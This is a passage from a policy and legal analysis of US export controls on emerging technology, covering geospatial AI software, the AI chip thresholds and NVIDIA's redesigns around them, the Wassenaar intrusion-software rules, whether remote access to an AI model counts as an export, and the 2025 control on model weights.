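The department took comments until January 2019, and in August 2020 it asked similar questions about foundational technologies. The following year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the department for having done little else. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place*, the commission said that the law required Commerce to draw up lists of both kinds of technology and use them to decide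 on new controls.

As the commission said, Commerce had published no such lists, but BIS had by then controlled some individual technologies. In October 2020 it added six that the Wassenaar states had agreed on in December 2019, including software for designing the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking. So the controls that BIS called "emerging" often came from the ordinary Wassenaar cycle.

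In May 2022 BIS stopped trying to label each technology as emerging or foundational. It said that trying to distinguish them had delayed controls, and it now calls them all "Section 1758 technologies".

### A temporary entry for geospatial software

The first control from the AI category was very narrow. BIS used the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries it created in 2012 for items missing from the Commerce Control List. The Y stands for the product group's letter, so software goes into 0D521. BIS can add an item to the series if the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons.

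An 0Y521 entry lasts one year. If BIS neither renews it nor writes a permanent entry, the item returns to EAR99. BIS can renew the entry twice, for one year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to an international group. Any further renewal needs a special finding from the head of BIS. The temporary entry lets officials control an item before they have a permanent definition, and gives them a deadline for writing one.

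On 6 January 2020 BIS used the series for software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. The entry covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model common in image recognition, for this purpose. The software also had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
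- adjust the positive examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network to detect the object from the examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

With such a program, an analyst could mark a few dozen trucks on satellite images and have it search a whole region for more, whichever way they faced. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada.

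The entry covered only products with all four features. A product was outside it if, for example, the developer replaced the graphical interface with typed commands or trained the network without first rotating the examples. Software that used the same type of network to analyse medical scans was also outside the entry.

BIS set no accuracy threshold, so a program with all four features needed a licence even if it worked poorly, while one that found trucks more reliably by another method would have been outside the entry. Classification was easy because a company could check its product against the list of features without testing it. But the entry described one way of building a tool rather than the ability that made the tool useful to an army.

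BIS renewed the entry in January 2021 and January 2022, extending it to January 2023, the normal three-year limit. International agreement was unusually difficult during that period. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the plenary that opened on 30 November 2022 was the first since 2019, because of COVID. When it opened, the temporary control had about five weeks left.

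### How chip designers responded to a threshold

BIS moved much faster on AI chips. In late August 2022 it told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and on 7 October it published a rule with a new list entry, 3A090. The first version set two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- a processing score of at least 4,800;
- the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

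The entry's second condition was about link speed because companies train large AI models on many chips at once, and those chips have to share results constantly. The A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the entry covered it.

The A800, which NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers by November 2022, had the same processing score as the A100 but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with a similar reduction in link speed from the H100. Customers lost some efficiency when they connected many chips, but each chip could do as much arithmetic as before.

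On 17 October 2023, BIS announced a new version of the entry that dropped the link speed condition and added the performance density test. The A800's processing score alone now put it above the limit. Companies had until 17 November to comply, but on 23 October the government told NVIDIA to apply the rule to its data-centre chips at once.

NVIDIA then designed the H20, which fell just outside two parts of the revised entry. One part covers chips with scores of at least 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Another covers chips with scores from 1,600, but only if their density is at least 3.2, and the H20's was about 2.9. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the government again acted by letter and required a licence for the H20.

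NVIDIA designed chips that fell outside the limits of both versions of the entry. The 2022 version failed mainly because it depended on a feature that NVIDIA could reduce without much loss to the buyer, so China could still buy chips with the full arithmetic speed of the originals. Under the second version, the best legal substitute had about 15% of the H100's score.

### How long a control takes

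The table compares the time between an early official or commercial step and the control that followed.

| Technology | Starting point | Control | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar's 2025 changes | Proposals, about March 2025 on the usual calendar | EU list, 20 November 2026 | 20 months |
| Geospatial image-analysis software | US notice on emerging technologies, 19 November 2018 | US temporary entry, 6 January 2020 | 13 months |
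| Quantum computers | Same notice | US entry, 6 September 2024 | 5 years 9 months |
| Quantum computers | Same notice | EU-wide entry, 15 November 2025 | 7 years |
| AI model weights | Same notice | US entry, January 2025 | 6 years 2 months |
| NVIDIA's A800 chip | On sale, November 2022 | US rule, October 2023 | 11 months |

The longest delays should be interpreted with some caution, because the 2018 notice asked for comments on whole fields and did not identify a product ready for control. Quantum computers were much less capable then, and an entry written in 2019 might have used the wrong parameter. For model weights, the wait did not end with the control, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and states that it was never enforced.

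The Wassenaar figure is a better guide to the normal pace. Nearly a year of that time passed after the states had agreed. The United Kingdom was slower still. Its changes are due to take effect on 1 December 2026, three days short of a year after the plenary ended, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a copy of the official notice.

One good reason to take time over an entry is that the companies that have to use a definition can often see problems its drafters missed. Evans writes that COCOM invented composite theoretical performance, the old measure for computers, purely for its own list. It gave the negotiators a clear definition, but no company used it, and manufacturers had to take special measurements during production to find out whether their machines needed a licence. The undefined "TOPS" in the 2022 chip rule caused similar trouble.

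Allied agreement is another reason for listing technologies slowly. The United States controlled the geospatial software quickly, but the control did not cover foreign programs outside US jurisdiction. The controls on quantum computers took years, but by the end of 2025 a buyer refused by an American company would have faced similar restrictions in Britain and throughout the EU. Removing an unnecessary Wassenaar control also requires going through the yearly cycle again, so a hasty addition can burden exporters for a long time.

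BIS can avoid much of this delay by making a rule first and consulting afterwards. Its November 2026 rule on advanced chips took effect the day it was published and gave the public 60 days to comment. This leaves buyers no time to stock up before the control begins, but companies can point out mistakes only after the rule already applies to them.

The pace of listing is a bigger problem for AI models, because in 2026 the leading developers released new models months or even weeks apart. A developer with a new model every three months would release six or seven in the 20 months that Wassenaar's 2025 changes took to reach the EU list. If officials based an entry's threshold on what the best model could do when they proposed it, several later models would probably exceed that threshold by the time the entry became law. Officials could set the threshold higher to allow for progress, as they did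 with computers in the 1990s, but they would then have to predict what models could do almost two years later.

The delay matters most for models with published weights, because a new list entry cannot recover copies already held abroad. A late control can still cut off foreign users of a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

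## Intrusion software: defining a control by what software does

The 2020 geospatial entry described how a program was built. In December 2013, the Wassenaar states had tried the more ambitious approach of defining a type of software by what it does. They called it "intrusion software", broadly meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The United States took more than eight years to bring the resulting controls into force.

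The states were concerned about companies that sell spyware to governments. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, gives the example of FinFisher, which its parent company marketed to secret police agencies. It used weaknesses in software update procedures to secretly install spyware on people's computers. In *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, hoped the new controls would make licensing officers give enough weight to human rights.

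### The 2013 definition

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the definition, which has two parts. Under the first, someone must have specially designed or modified the program to do at least one of these things:

- avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems;
- defeat protective countermeasures, which are techniques for making sure that code runs safely. One example is sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the system.

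The program must also do at least one of the following:

- extract data from a computer or network-capable device, or modify data on it;
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

Network-capable devices include phones and smart electricity meters.

A backup program copies every file on a laptop, but it does not meet the first part of the definition because it does not hide from antivirus software or defeat any protection. Spyware that hides on a phone and copies messages meets both parts. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, can also meet both, for instance by escaping a browser's sandbox and making the browser run an attacker's instructions.

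The definition excludes some products that might otherwise come close to meeting it: debuggers, hypervisors (which run several operating systems on one machine), reverse engineering tools, copy-protection software, and programs that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover equipment.

The definition sets no threshold for how well the program hides or how much data it takes. It also does not depend on whether the computer's owner agreed to the intrusion, so a researcher's demonstration can meet it as fully as a criminal's attack.

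### Controlling the tools around the software

The 2013 Wassenaar entries cover systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it. They do not cover intrusion software itself, so the spyware on a victim's phone is uncontrolled, even though the console an operator uses to send it there needs a licence.

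According to Just Security, the drafters were trying to separate exploits from surveillance products, which take much more labour and more extensive software to build. This choice also had a practical benefit. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that sending an exploit to a computer abroad is not a controlled export under these entries, and that BIS would not ask a company for details of an undisclosed flaw as a condition of a licence.

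At the same meeting, the states added an entry for equipment that monitors internet traffic across a whole city or country. The entry covers only systems that perform every function on a list, including searching the traffic for personal information and mapping relationships between users. Commenters in the United States later objected to this entry far less than to the entries on intrusion software.

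### The 2015 proposal

BIS published a draft US rule on 20 May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports for the US government. BIS planned to review some applications favourably, including those for most foreign subsidiaries of US companies and for the governments of four close allies.

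But BIS would normally have refused a licence for products with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence in a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Applicants would have had to state whether their product supported either capability, and BIS could have asked for the relevant source code.

BIS expected that most of the products were already under its encryption controls, and said it did not know what effect the rule would have. It said the entries covered some penetration testing products, which companies use to break into their own or their clients' networks to find weaknesses. The technology control covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

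Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a browser made by a German company and writes an exploit to prove the flaw is real. The researcher could have sent the company the exploit without a licence, but might have needed one to send an unpublished explanation of how to develop it. Publishing the explanation would have avoided the control, since published technology is generally outside the EAR, but it would also have revealed the flaw to attackers before the company had fixed it.

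BIS received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the main objections under three headings:

- the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the products that the states wanted to control;
- the rule put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business that improves security;
- the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

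Privacy International supported controls on spyware, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* warned that the draft lacked strong and clear protection for security research. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States update* traces many of the objections to the Wassenaar wording, which BIS had copied into its draft. BIS could have added its own exceptions to the draft, but the United States instead went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate the original text.

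### The 2017 amendments

The negotiations took two years, and the states published the result in December 2017. They made three main changes.

One change was to use "command and control" in place of the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule Commerce cybersecurity controls were years in the making* (2021) describes this as an attempt to cover products only when someone uses them maliciously. The new wording is narrower, since a laboratory tool that only exchanges data with captured spyware fits it less easily. But it does not separate malicious from authorised use, because a penetration tester also has to command the software that breaks into a client's network. BIS says that much penetration testing software is specially designed to do this.

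The states also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Texas could now send the German company both the exploit and the explanation. Sending the same explanation to a company that collects exploits for attackers would not be exempt.

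The last change exempted software designed only to deliver updates. To qualify, an update must run only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and it must not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a tool for controlling such software.

### The 2021 rule and Licence Exception ACE

BIS published its new rule on 21 October 2021. The Commerce Department said it wanted to help ensure that US companies were not "fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021). The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised it that May.

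The rule created two ECCNs. 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, and 4D004 covers software for the same purposes. The rule also added paragraph 4E001.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. As in the 2015 draft, the entries apply to every destination except Canada, but BIS added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that removes the need for a licence in most cases.

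The table summarises how ACE applies to tools for intrusion software, based on eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the current text of the regulation.

| Recipient | Does ACE cover the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran or Cuba | No |
| A government body of a country that BIS lists as a security, weapons proliferation or arms embargo concern | No, with narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident response teams in a few countries |
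| A private customer in a country of national security concern or under a US arms embargo, such as China | Only if it is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or medical institution, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Most other customers | Yes |

In every row, ACE is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

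BIS estimated that ACE would cover 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries and that only 50 a year would require a licence application. It put the cost of all the extra applications under the rule at $2,520 a year. These figures are rough, because BIS had no trade data for the new entries and counted only the time needed to fill in the form. Companies also have to classify their products and check their customers, even when they do not need a licence. Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware US finally enacts intrusion software rule* notes that the rule imposes such costs on harmless activities too.

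Some hacking tools belong under older entries. A product that uses certain kinds of encryption stays in the encryption entry, 5D002, which has its own licence exception. That exception did not at first include the condition on unauthorised use, so an exporter might have been able to avoid the condition because its product encrypted data. BIS added the condition in May 2022 to close this potential loophole, according to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022).

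### Three products under the final text

Suppose an American company sells a console from which police officers can infect suspects' phones, send instructions to the spyware and read the messages it collects. If no older entry applies, the console falls under 4D004, or under 4A005 if the company sells it as a complete system with hardware. It is "specially designed" because its developers gave it the properties peculiarly responsible for delivering and commanding the spyware. The release for general-purpose products does not apply, because the developers intended this use.

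Another release, for software developed only for use with EAR99 items, would not help the company under BIS's reading, even though BIS classifies the spyware itself as EAR99. If it did, the release would free almost everything the entry is meant to control. BIS gives a commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits that unlock phones as an example of a product under 4D004.

The company would need a licence even if the customer were the police force of a friendly country. ACE would not cover the sale, because the officers would be reading messages without the phone owner's authorisation and the text makes no exception for a court warrant.

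A penetration testing tool may be technically very similar to the spyware console. Many tools that testers use are outside the entry, including port scanners, which look for open connections, and vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. According to BIS, a tool is also uncontrolled if its developers did not design it to avoid detection by monitoring tools. But a tool specially designed to launch exploits that meet the definition of intrusion software falls under 4D004, for the same reason as the spyware console.

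The tester usually does not need a licence, because of who the customer is and what the tool is for. ACE covers sales to a German manufacturer that wants to test its own network and to a private Chinese bank. It would cover a sale to a Chinese manufacturer only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, not for improving security in general. A sale to a Chinese ministry would need a licence whatever the purpose. Someone who publishes the tool for anyone to download needs neither a licence nor ACE.

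A general-purpose AI model that can write a working exploit when asked is harder to classify. The exploit may be intrusion software, but intrusion software itself is not controlled. The model's classification therefore depends on whether it is software specially designed to generate intrusion software.

The catch depends on whether development gave the model properties peculiarly responsible for this function. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* illustrates the test with a garage door opener, which can send a signal that might set off explosives but is not specially designed to do so, partly because its range is short and its encoding is simple. A model that writes poor exploits resembles the opener. A model that regularly defeats modern protections is harder to exclude on these grounds because it performs the controlled function well, even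 though it uses the same abilities to write ordinary programs.

If the definition covers the model as software, the release for general-purpose products will probably exclude it, provided the developer kept the necessary records. If the developer also expected customers to build the model into controlled hacking tools, the release for products meant for both controlled and uncontrolled items could apply instead. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains that a product's first use and main market do not affect these releases. A model could therefore stay outside 4D004 even if people discovered after its launch that it could write exploits and most customers then used it for that.

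The result may change if a company trains the model further for use in an attack platform, because 4D004 also covers software "modified" for that purpose. The entry could also cover a program built around the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on software containing nine planted weaknesses. The model found all nine when it ran inside a purpose-built pipeline. It found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the software when they removed the pipeline's handcrafted parts, though it cited the right line of code for two. Finding flaws is not enough to bring a product under 4D004, but a similar pipeline that also delivered exploits could be controlled while the model inside it was not.

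This leaves a gap if officials are worried about the model itself. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how BIS restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026.

### The price of a workable definition

The EAR still define intrusion software in the words the Wassenaar states agreed on in 2013. The states and BIS made the control workable mainly by exempting certain recipients and purposes, which took until March 2022. A spyware console and a penetration testing tool have the same classification, so an exporter has to find out what the customer intends to do with the software.

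Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. For training courses, BIS tells exporters to consider who will attend, why they need the training, what they will receive and what they will do with it. For example, an American specialist can use the ACE licence exception to train the security staff of a corporate partner in China to respond to attacks. But the specialist needs a licence to share controlled software with Chinese government officials who join the session.

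## What counts as exporting an AI model

A licence requirement applies only when someone exports the item. A company exports a lathe by shipping it to another country, but a developer can give foreigners access to an AI model in several ways. It can copy the weights to a server abroad, let a foreign employee work with them, or post them on the internet. It can also keep the weights in its own country and let foreign customers prompt the model, and some of the answers may contain technical information that needs its own licence. Lawyers disagree most about prompting, which is how most people use these models.

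### The legal definitions

The EAR defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. It can take any form, including a blueprint or an engineer's spoken advice. Information that is "necessary" for an item counts as technology, but list entries usually control only the part that is "required", which is a narrower term. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes "necessary", while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to "required". The definition also mentions "models" as a form technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that word to at least 1996, so its drafters did not have today's AI in mind.

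Software comes in two forms. Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the version that a computer runs.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also counts releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. Foreign persons are, broadly, people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies incorporated outside the United States. A deemed export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

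A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing. BIS adopted this wording in 2016. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained at the time that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. "Potential access" to technology is not a release either, because it does not reveal anything.

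Three exclusions matter for AI models:

- **Published material.** Apart from some encryption software and firearms files, technology and software are outside the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on an open website or in a library.
- **Object code inside the United States.** Giving object code to a foreign person in California is not a deemed export, though sending it abroad is an export.
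- **Encrypted files.** Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who hands over the password, knowing that this will release the contents, needs the same permission as for handing over the contents.

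An act can be an export without needing a licence. Since BIS deleted the list entry for model weights in November 2026, exporting most weights has needed a licence only if the destination is under embargo, the user or use is prohibited, or BIS has sent the developer a letter.

### When the weights change hands

A developer that uploads its weights from California to a data centre in Ireland exports them, even if it owns the computers at both ends. The definition of an export covers both technology and software, so the weights can count as either. The developer can keep a backup copy outside that definition by encrypting it, but this exclusion does not clearly apply once a server in Ireland decrypts the weights to run the model.

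Whether sharing weights with a foreign employee counts as an export is less certain. A developer that lets an Indian engineer in California copy the weights makes a deemed export to India if the weights are technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. BIS also put weights in the technology group when it listed them in 2025.

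With that entry gone, a lawyer could argue that weights are closer to object code, since people run them rather than read them. On that view, the engineer could work with the file in California without causing a deemed export, but would export it by taking it home to India. Rozenshtein warns that a strict control on weights could exclude some of the researchers a developer needs to fix a dangerous model.

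Weights posted for anyone to download are not subject to the EAR, but weights sent only to selected researchers who promise not to share them still are, because the promise restricts further dissemination. BIS could narrow this exclusion for weights by issuing a rule, as it did for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published-material exclusion when the government restricted its models in June 2026, because the public already had wide access to them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the exclusion's text, because Anthropic's customers could use the models but never received copies they could pass on.

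### Cloud computing before AI models

When someone in Brazil sends a prompt to a model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer goes to Brazil. Long before companies sold access to AI models this way, BIS considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, its written answers to questions about how the EAR apply.

The January 2009 opinion concerned companies that let customers run programs on the companies' computers over the internet. BIS (2009) concluded that supplying computing power is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, sending the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual is an export.

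BIS kept one restriction on the service itself. A US provider needs a licence if it knows that its computers will directly assist a chemical or biological weapons project anywhere, or a missile project in certain countries. This restriction covers what Americans do, so it can apply even when nothing is exported.

In January 2011 BIS advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for its foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The export lawyer Clif Burns (2011) objected in *Once More Unto the Breach* that whoever gives a foreign national access to technology is making the deemed export. The BIS opinion concerns customers' data, so it gives an AI developer little guidance on employees who handle the developer's own weights.

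The opinion closest to an AI service is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It dealt with an online store whose customers send data to software on a US server and get the results back, without downloading the software. BIS found no export of software, even when the software was a restricted encryption product and the customer was a foreign government. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without export authorisation.

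However, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain further. It could have meant that the processed result might sometimes contain controlled information.

### Whether using a model releases it

According to Mayer Brown, companies have widely relied on the three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. That month, the Commerce Department nevertheless required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. Mayer Brown describes the claim that API access is an export as novel.

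The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will defend this claim by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of prompts and trains another model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities without its developer seeing the original's weights. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities in this way. The government can argue that access should count as a release if it can give a foreign competitor much of what the weights would.

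The essay replies that a customer who could distil a model has only potential access to its technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not enough to count as an export. It also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

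The comparison with object code works only for a foreign person inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. For a user in Brazil, the 2014 opinion is a better response to the government, because only the model's output crosses the border. Distillation also takes far more prompts than an ordinary customer sends. At most, the distillation argument would justify restricting heavy, systematic use. It does not show that a foreign customer who asks for help with one spreadsheet has received the model.

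The government could also rely on a paragraph on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. Under that paragraph, a key that lets a customer use a program needs the same licence as the program. An API key also lets a customer use a program, so one could argue that it needs a licence whenever the model does. But BIS wrote the paragraph about licence keys for software and hardware that exporters supply to customers, and did not mention programs that stay on the seller's server.

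### When the answer is technology

A foreign customer may receive controlled information even if using the model is not an export. In the EAR's example of a product that becomes controlled at 400 megahertz, only methods D and E are "required" technology. If a model's output described those methods to a user abroad, and they were unpublished, the output itself could be an export of controlled technology. It would clearly have been released, because the user could read it on the screen.

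Rozenshtein raises this possibility for answers that could help with cyberattacks. The existing controls on hacking tools would not cover an exploit written by a model. An unpublished explanation of how to develop intrusion software could fall under 4E001.c, though the ACE licence exception would often apply.

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article from the Law Reform Institute, makes the fullest case for treating a model's answers as technology. It argues that the legal definitions depend on what information contains, regardless of whether an engineer or a model produced it. The institute worked with a specialist who had analysed for the State Department whether its weapons rules covered particular items. Together they asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons.

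Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that models can produce controlled types of information, but not how useful that information would be. The result concerns the State Department's weapons rules, though the article makes the same legal argument about the EAR.

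Developers might argue that their models' answers are published material because the models learned from public text. Just Security accepts this argument for many answers. But a model can combine facts from many sources into instructions that have never appeared anywhere, and sending an answer to one customer does not publish it. A developer would have to check whether the information in an answer was already public.

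The article treats the developer as the exporter because the developer decides who can use the model and with which safeguards. In 2009, BIS decided that a cloud provider was not the exporter of data that a customer produced on the provider's computers. But the cloud customer supplied the program and the data, so any know-how in the result was the customer's own. Someone who asks an AI model how to build a radar component may supply only the question, in which case the know-how in the answer comes from the model.

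The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the June order restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled answers. Answers that a model has not yet generated are also only potentially available. Mayer Brown adds that the government did not name the items for which the models were supposedly necessary. These are good objections to using the theory to justify that order, but they do not show that a particular answer containing unpublished, controlled information can be exported freely.

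The theory is therefore stronger for individual answers than for a ban on access. Most of what a model that could reveal controlled know-how produces is translations, summaries and ordinary code. Rozenshtein argues that the government could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, by showing that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. But checking each answer is impractical, because an expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. The licence requirement also depends on the user's location and, for people in the United States, nationality, and users can conceal both.

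### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's tracking page for the bill. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page still showed it there in August. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick has been with the same committee since December 2025, according to wtfvote.us. Both bills will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

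The House bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access, over a network from another location, to an item subject to US jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This wording could cover both AI chips and AI models. It could also apply inside the United States, for example to a foreign student in California who uses a model on a server in Virginia.

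The bill would add remote access to BIS's general powers but would not change section 1758, the provision on emerging technologies that the Commerce Department cited in June. Officials who wanted to restrict access to an AI model under the new law would probably have to use the general powers instead.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority, since Congress would otherwise not need to add it. This argument has some merit, and other legislators appear to share the assumption. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two House members introduced a separate bill in June to let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. They described foreign rental of computing power as a loophole in the existing controls. However, legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt, and a bill that has passed only one chamber does not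 determine what a 2018 statute means. BIS's own opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency interpreted its rules for more than a decade.

### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote computing without classifying it as an export, by placing an end-use control on the AI chips that companies ship to data centres abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will directly or indirectly supply certain companies with computing power above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. The rule applies if the company receiving the computing power, or its ultimate parent, is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

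Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. An operator could not avoid the control by placing 500 H100s in each of two buildings that share work over a network.

The control also applies if the use changes later. If the operator of a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and then rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

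The rule calls the chips "advanced SI" items. Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The new name does not mean that a chip or model has passed a new test of ability.

BIS applies the control by attaching a condition to an export or a later transfer abroad. The control therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia, since nobody has sent them abroad. A similar control for AI models would have the same limit. BIS could require a developer that sends weights to a data centre in Ireland to restrict who uses the model there, but it would have no export to attach this condition to if the developer ran the model only in the United States.

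### Foreign testers and their results

The same distinctions affect who can test a model for dangerous abilities. If a developer lets a British evaluator send prompts through an API, the cloud opinions suggest that it has not exported the model. Sending the evaluator the weights is an export, and BIS could immediately require a licence for it by letter. A developer could reduce this risk by running the evaluator's tests on its own computers, including tests that involve further training, and returning only the results.

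A university team abroad could need a licence to receive a model's weights even if it publishes its findings freely. The EAR exclude technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, but BIS does not extend this exclusion to technology that the researchers receive in order to do the work.

Sharing a model's test results can count as an export even when nobody shares its weights. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes tests in which specialists try to draw out a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Many of these specialists are foreign nationals. If a US tester in Washington sends a British colleague in California a transcript containing unpublished, controlled information about a toxin, that is a deemed export to the United Kingdom.

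A licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish such tests in weeks. Under the EAR, exporters can send certain biological technology without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. The State Department's rules for information about pathogens designed or modified for military use are stricter, requiring authorisation for nearly all foreign recipients, including Canadians, Britons and Australians.

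What testers write down affects whether their records count as technology under the EAR. A statement that a model answered 60% of the questions correctly probably doesn't, because nobody needs that information to produce a toxin, but the transcript of a correct answer might. Publishing the transcript would take it outside the EAR but would also give it to the people the test was meant to guard against.

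Confidentiality agreements can also affect whether evaluation results are subject to the EAR. Research can still count as intended for publication if a sponsor reviews the paper solely to make sure it does not accidentally reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. But if the evaluator lets the developer suppress findings for other reasons, the results no longer qualify, and any technology in them can become subject to the EAR.

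In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a licence exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept regular audits. They want a matching exemption from the State Department, because an exception in the EAR would not cover information under the department's weapons rules. They also see a benefit in applying export controls to a model's answers, because a developer that may be responsible for what its public model tells foreign users has a reason to check those answers before release.

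## Training compute as a measure of capability: the control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS chose which AI models to control based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", or weights, of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS never enforced the entry, but its text shows how officials tried to fit a general-purpose model into a control list.

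### What a developer would have had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security would have refused by default applications to export covered weights to most destinations, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could use the model permanently. It would have approved applications by default for 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

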